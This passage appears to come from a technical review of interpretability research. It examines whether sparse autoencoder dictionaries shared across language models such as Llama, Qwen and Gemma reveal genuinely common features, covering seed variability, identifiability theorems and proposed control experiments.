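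In another test, the researchers described 90 features separately for each model, then compared the descriptions. For 88 of them, all four descriptions were of the same concept. But the researchers had chosen most of these features partly for their high correlation across models, so the result doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

Features with the same meaning can also have different effects in different models. When the researchers added a feature's direction to each model's activations, the 30 tokens it promoted most had a median overlap of 0.19 between models, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. This measure understates the similarity somewhat, because one model may promote an English word and another its Chinese translation. Still, the evidence that the models share a feature's meaning is much stronger than the evidence that they use the feature in the same way.

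### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes. According to Ognev and colleagues, such autoencoders disagree on most features. They also compared two autoencoders, both trained on activations from the same Qwen3 model. They matched each feature in one with the most correlated feature in the other, and the median correlation was 0.77.

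The random seed affects any comparison of separately trained dictionaries. If a Llama feature has no match in Qwen's dictionary, it may be private to Llama, or training with another seed might have produced a match. The baseline should be how closely two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds match each other. Only differences beyond that baseline count as evidence of a private feature.

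Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that interpretability research should prioritize feature consistency. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out a practical problem with inconsistency. If two runs give different features, the instruction "reduce hostility" translates into two different edits to the same activations.

Dictionaries may vary across seeds because several fit the data equally well, or because there is a single best dictionary that training often misses. Deciding between these explanations requires a theorem about which dictionaries fit the data.

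### When sparse codes determine the dictionary

Squires and Ravikumar treat concept extraction as identifying a model that generates the activations. Their main theorem is that the concepts are identifiable if the only changes of concepts allowed by both the assumed distributions and the assumed mixing are harmless ones, such as renumbering. Applied to independent components and linear mixing, the theorem gives the classical result for ICA.

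For sparse autoencoders, they assume x = Gc, where the columns of G are the feature directions and at most s entries of c are nonzero. Two further conditions are needed:

- Every combination of s features can occur.
- Any 2s columns of G are linearly independent. Equivalently, the *spark* of G, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, exceeds 2s.

The data then determine G and c up to the order and scale of the features. For example, three different directions in a plane have spark 3, because any two are independent but all three are not. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines, which give the directions. If two are active at a time, the activations fill the plane and the directions can't be recovered.

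If this held for each of two models, shared features would be easy to find, because a shared feature's strength in one model would be proportional to its strength in the other on all text. But the first condition excludes the earlier case of a private feature active only when the tone is hostile.

Squires and Ravikumar suggest testing a trained decoder by checking its spark. An exact check is computationally intractable, so they point to lower bounds based on μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns. The standard bound is spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ. With 128 active features, the spark must exceed 256, so μ would have to be below 0.004. But μ is at least 0.021 for any 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions, so this bound can't be used to show that a dictionary of SharedSAE's size has a large enough spark, even if it does.

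The theorem also assumes an exact fit, but SharedSAE leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. Squires and Ravikumar list this kind of misfit as an open problem.

### Activations as mixtures of log-probabilities

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, ask what training on next-token prediction should put into the activations in the first place. In their model, discrete concepts z_1, …, z_ℓ, such as tense or topic, generate both a context x and the next token. The concepts may depend on one another. The theorem has three conditions:

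- The output vectors of the tokens point in enough different directions.
- The context almost determines the concepts.
- The distribution of the concepts differs little from one next token to another.

For a language model that predicts the next token optimally, the final representation is then approximately

f(x) ≈ Aℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log p(z_i | x) for every value of every concept. The matrix A is unknown, so the theorem identifies a linear mixture of the concepts and no single concept. The third condition also becomes stricter as the context becomes more informative. In the limit, the next token reveals almost nothing about the concepts, so real text can satisfy the conditions only roughly.

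To separate the concepts, Liu and colleagues also assume that the probabilities are sparse, with most of them near zero. But the mixture is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities. The spark theorem requires the same vector to be both sparse and linearly mixed, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

They tested the method on five models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained classifiers on 27 contrasts, each changing a single concept, to estimate the log-probabilities, and compared these estimates with the learned features. The best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for standard sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few examples, the differences were not statistically significant. These tests measure whether the features are accurate and useful, but another set of features could do equally well on them.

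The theorem gives a reason to expect shared features. The log-probabilities depend on the text, not the network, so two optimal models should contain different linear mixtures of the same numbers. If neither mixture lost any information, a linear map would convert one model's activations into the other's. In Ognev and colleagues' data, the best linear maps explained only 61% of the variance on average. But the data came from layers about 85% of the way through each model, whereas the theorem concerns the final representation.

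### Concepts that form a sparse hierarchy

A third approach recovers individual concepts by assuming that few connections link them. In the model of Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, simple visual concepts such as wheels combine into higher-level ones such as bicycles, and a text description sits at the top. The authors call their guiding principle *causal minimality*, meaning that the true model is the simplest one that explains the data. The theorem has four conditions:

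- The image determines the concepts at every level, through a smooth invertible function.
- The distributions are smooth.
- The distribution of the parts changes in enough different ways as the higher-level concept changes.
- For each part, some group of higher-level concepts has only that part in common.

If a learned model fits the data and has no more connections than the true one, each of its concepts matches one true concept, up to an invertible function. The reasoning resembles that of Yao and colleagues for overlapping views. If bicycles and carts have only wheels in common, comparing their two blocks of concepts isolates wheels.

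The third condition requires that the same parts be possible under several values of the higher-level concept. But the paper's equations make each higher-level concept an exact function of its parts, so a given set of parts allows only one value. The theorem therefore applies only if that function includes some randomness.

Kong and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image generators at three stages of denoising and used a causal discovery algorithm to connect the features. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, switching off the strongest feature at the noisiest stage changed the image by a perceptual distance of 0.220, compared with 0.020 and 0.002 at the later stages, which supports the idea of a hierarchy. Too little sparsity gave a tangled graph and too much removed needed concepts, but the researchers judged this by eye. Their autoencoders also limit how many features are active at once, whereas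 the theorem limits how many connections each concept has.

### Did the dictionary find the sharing or impose it?

SharedSAE may work because the models already have common features. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, would explain why they do, though Koepke and colleagues dispute how far models converge. SharedSAE's success on new text and with newly attached models fits this explanation. So does the finding that joint selection does little harm, since models with unrelated features would have to split the 128 places.

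On the other reading, the training objective creates much of the apparent sharing by favoring a dictionary whose features match across models over many other adequate ones. One of Ognev and colleagues' own experiments supports this. Removing the cross-reconstruction term lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70, but the variance explained barely changed, from 94.5% to 94.3% of the separate autoencoders' level. Two dictionaries can thus describe each model almost equally well but differ in how much sharing they show between models.

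The number of private features depends even more on the design. When checked, only 24 of SharedSAE's candidate private features responded in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder has as many private features as its designers reserve. Shared features may also have displaced private ones in SharedSAE, as they can in a crosscoder.

The two readings are partly compatible. The agreement on new text shows that the models encode common information, because an encoder that had only memorized its training data could not produce that agreement. It remains uncertain whether these features are the natural units of that information, and whether the information comes from training.

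### Controls that could decide

The most informative missing control is a set of randomly initialized models. All the models are given the same text, and even an untrained network's activations depend on which word it has just processed, so a shared dictionary for four untrained networks might also contain a feature for "free" that agrees across all of them. Retesting the dictionary on Wikipedia doesn't separate what the models learned from similarities that come from the text, because all four models were still given the same sentences. Ognev and colleagues nevertheless concluded from that test, where the median correlation was 0.72, that the sharing is a property of the models.

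Feature descriptions need the same control. Joshi and colleagues cite results like those in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) as a warning that features can score well without reflecting meaningful structure.

A test that needs little compute would attach an untrained copy of Llama to the frozen SharedSAE dictionary. If the untrained copy matched the trained Llama on word features but failed on features for geology or religious discourse, only the geology and religion features would be evidence of learned convergence. Comparing models trained on unrelated material, such as one trained only on code and another only on fiction, would then show how much of that convergence comes from similar training data.

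A shared dictionary could also miss real differences between models, and planting known differences would test for this. Ognev and colleagues generated three synthetic models from 512 known concepts, and the shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate autoencoders did. A harder test would be to fine-tune one real model to have a private feature, then check whether the dictionary represents that feature, merges it with a shared one or leaves it out.

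Finally, researchers could compare the shared dictionary across training runs. Runs with three different seeds explained the same fraction of variance to within 0.003, but dictionaries with different features can reconstruct equally well. Matching features across those runs would show which ones recur and how often each is classified as shared. If a feature is private to Gemma in one run and shared in another, its label depends more on the seed than on Gemma.
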